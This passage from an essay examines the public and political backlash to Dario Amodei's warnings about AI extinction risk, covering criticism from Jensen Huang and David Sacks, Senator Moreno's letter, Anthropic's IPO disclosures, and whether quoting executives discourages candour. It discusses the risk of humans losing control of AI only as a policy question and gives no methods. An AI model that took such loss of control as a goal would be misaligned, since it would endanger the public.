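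Anthropic lost little by ignoring the letters, since few people would have read a reply. But Reichstadter had asked what gave Amodei the right to put other people's lives at risk, and his interviews and essays don't settle that question. Amodei could have answered it in writing without meeting anyone.

### Attacks on the warning

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has been the most prominent businessman to attack the warnings, mainly those about jobs. He called the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous", and said that chief executives who make such claims have a "God complex" and confuse jobs with the tasks that make them up. He also thought such claims were making it harder for the industry to hire. A false alarm can do harm, for instance if young people give up on a career that would have suited them. But these criticisms don't address extinction, because Amodei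 could be wrong about office jobs and still be right about the risk of losing control of AI.

Sacks, the investor who advises President Trump on technology, has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He argues that Amodei's strategy is "regulatory capture", in which a company uses fear to obtain rules that only it can easily follow. He also argues that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". In August he told Amodei's supporters that a federal regulator would be a "DMV for AI" (the DMV is the American office where drivers queue for licences) and that China would not accept the same constraints.

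Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. This is a better answer for start-ups than for Anthropic's large rivals because, as Karpf points out, Amodei wants the government to impose testing practices that Anthropic already follows. Kahn adds that regulation needn't destroy competition, citing San Francisco, which has food safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants.

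Even if Sacks were right about Amodei's motives, his argument would not answer most of the campaigners' case. Stop AI and ControlAI want to prohibit the product that Anthropic hopes to sell, and it is hard to see how a company could turn a ban on its own business to its advantage. Sacks also concedes, in his phrase about centralisation, that AI is extremely powerful. In September he called for a halt to Anthropic's share sale until Coxon's claims were investigated, which is an odd demand if he regards such claims as a sales tactic.

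Amodei's critics sometimes use his supposed words as freely as campaigners do. On the same podcast, Baker said that "multiple people I trust" had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks observed that Amodei himself hadn't directly denied it. Baker gave no date, recording or named witness, whereas ControlAI's list, though one-sided, links each quotation to a source.

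A senior Pentagon official also dismissed the September warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. The phrase suggests a fear that feeds on itself, but true warnings can spread the same way. The Pentagon had been publicly fighting with Anthropic over how the government may use AI, so its officials were not neutral judges of the company's staff.

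Conservative newspapers were ruder. The Free Beacon's editors thought Amodei must be "the most annoying CEO in the country" for wanting to slow down. The Washington Examiner headlined *Anthropic Armageddon* with the claim that his fears "conveniently crush his competition", which is also Sacks's argument.

### Senator Moreno's letter

On 5 October 2026 Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "alarmist approach" to AI. Throughout the letter he called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, following President Trump's order that government agencies rename it.

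Moreno used much the same evidence as a campaigner would. He cited Coxon's accusations and Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. He quoted Amodei telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him", which paddo worded slightly differently. He added that Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

Moreno concluded from these quotations that Amodei's "instinct is to wreak havoc on the public SI discourse". He complained that such "panic-inducing commentary" didn't tell Americans how the technology could defend them against the threats it described. According to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, Moreno wanted Amodei to emphasize national security instead of worst cases.

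The coming share sale also troubled him. He wrote that he did not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest "their hard-earned savings" while warning them that the product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". Investors were discussing a valuation close to $2 trillion, which he put at about 42 times Anthropic's revenue. That multiple implies annual revenue of about $48 billion. Bloomberg had reported a pace of $65 billion in August, which would lower the multiple to about 31, still a very high figure.

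Moreno handled the 25% more carefully than many of Amodei's other critics. He kept Amodei's own description of the event and took his extinction figure from Hubinger, who, unlike Amodei, had given one. Moreno could have offered a more hopeful message by quoting the 75% from the same answer by Amodei.

In his letter, Moreno argues, as the campaigners do, that Amodei is inconsistent to build AI while saying it might end in disaster. But the campaigners want him to stop building it, while Moreno wants him to stop saying it. The inconsistency alone doesn't show which he should do, because either would resolve it.

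The choice depends on whether the warning is true. If it is, Moreno's solution leaves the danger in place and stops people from hearing about it, but if it is false, the campaigners' solution stops useful work for no reason. When the truth is uncertain, silence is usually the worse mistake, since people can decide whether to act on a warning only if they have heard it. Two months earlier, Sanders had written to the same man with the opposite demand. "Stand by your words," he told Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg.

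Moreno's complaint about investors is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had a legal duty to warn its investors and they would be worse off without the warning. This case is strange because the danger extends to people who buy no shares. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) recalls that the prospectus came out of railway manias, and argues that AI needs a second one for everybody else. Callender's product label would be a very short version of such a prospectus.

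Anthropic doesn't appear to have responded to Moreno in public. Three weeks later it published its full prospectus, which still included the warning about risks to humanity. Keeping the warning was a kind of response, though Anthropic's lawyers would hardly have let the company remove it.

### Does being quoted make executives less candid?

Executives who read the letters from Sanders and Moreno learn that politicians on either side can quote their frank remarks back at them, and they might reasonably decide to make fewer such remarks.

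There is some evidence that candour has become risky for AI companies. Anthropic's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business, Nolan reports. In late November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought people should eventually hand decisions over to AI, and it cited old remarks by Amodei about trusting AI with life-critical choices. Altman and Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said humans should stay in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, according to Newsweek, and said he had been distinguishing between AI that governs a society and AI that completes a task such as driving a car.

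Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei's complaint about slogans, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its story. Amodei spent the week before Thanksgiving explaining his complicated view, which executives with slogans did not have to do.

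Altman's calmer tone after 2023 also fits the theory, but he had commercial reasons to sound cheerful whether or not campaigners quoted him. Amodei's remark that the industry lied "for too long" likewise suggests that executives had their own reasons for holding back.

Amodei is the best evidence against the theory. Campaigners, journalists and senators have quoted him more than almost anyone, yet by September 2026 he was warning more loudly than before. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he called the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down". But he is only one case, and his company has built its name on safety, so his example can't prove that quoting does no harm. The State of AI notes that this reputation drew Coxon to Anthropic, so frankness helps recruitment, and that benefit may outweigh the embarrassment.

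Executives may keep talking about the risk but in vaguer terms. When Moreno wanted a number from Amodei in October 2026, he used one that was more than a year old. The campaigns may discourage promises more than warnings. Sanders and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have both quoted companies' commitments to pause, and a company can avoid that embarrassment by making no commitments. Anthropic dropped its own commitment in February, before either of them had used it in this way, so their campaigns can't have been the cause, but they do give other companies a reason not to make one.

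If executives did become more guarded, we could also infer less from their silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all AI executives are privately worried, and that half of the worried ones say so. When an executive says nothing, the chance that he is worried falls from 50% to 33%. If fear of being quoted leaves only a tenth of the worried ones speaking up, the chance falls only to 47%, and a listener learns almost nothing from the silence. The few who still spoke would be more believable, because they would plainly be accepting some harm to themselves by speaking.

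Campaigners answer that candour is worth little unless conduct changes too. They have a point, since an honest company and a secretive one that train the same model expose the world to the same risk. Karpf, who is outside the movement, makes the same complaint in remarking on the share sale. But candour also gives other people information they can act on. Sanders could hold OpenAI to its promise to halt only because OpenAI had written it down, and senators could ask about the Hugging Face break-in because they knew it had happened.

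A law could reduce the conflict by requiring companies to publish their estimates of catastrophic risk, as they must disclose risks to investors. No executive would then gain by keeping quiet while a rival spoke. The law could also require companies to state the event, the period and the reasoning behind each estimate. In the meantime, campaigners can help by quoting accurately, because an executive who expects "might be 10% to 25%" to be quoted as "a 25% chance of extinction" has a good reason to give no number.
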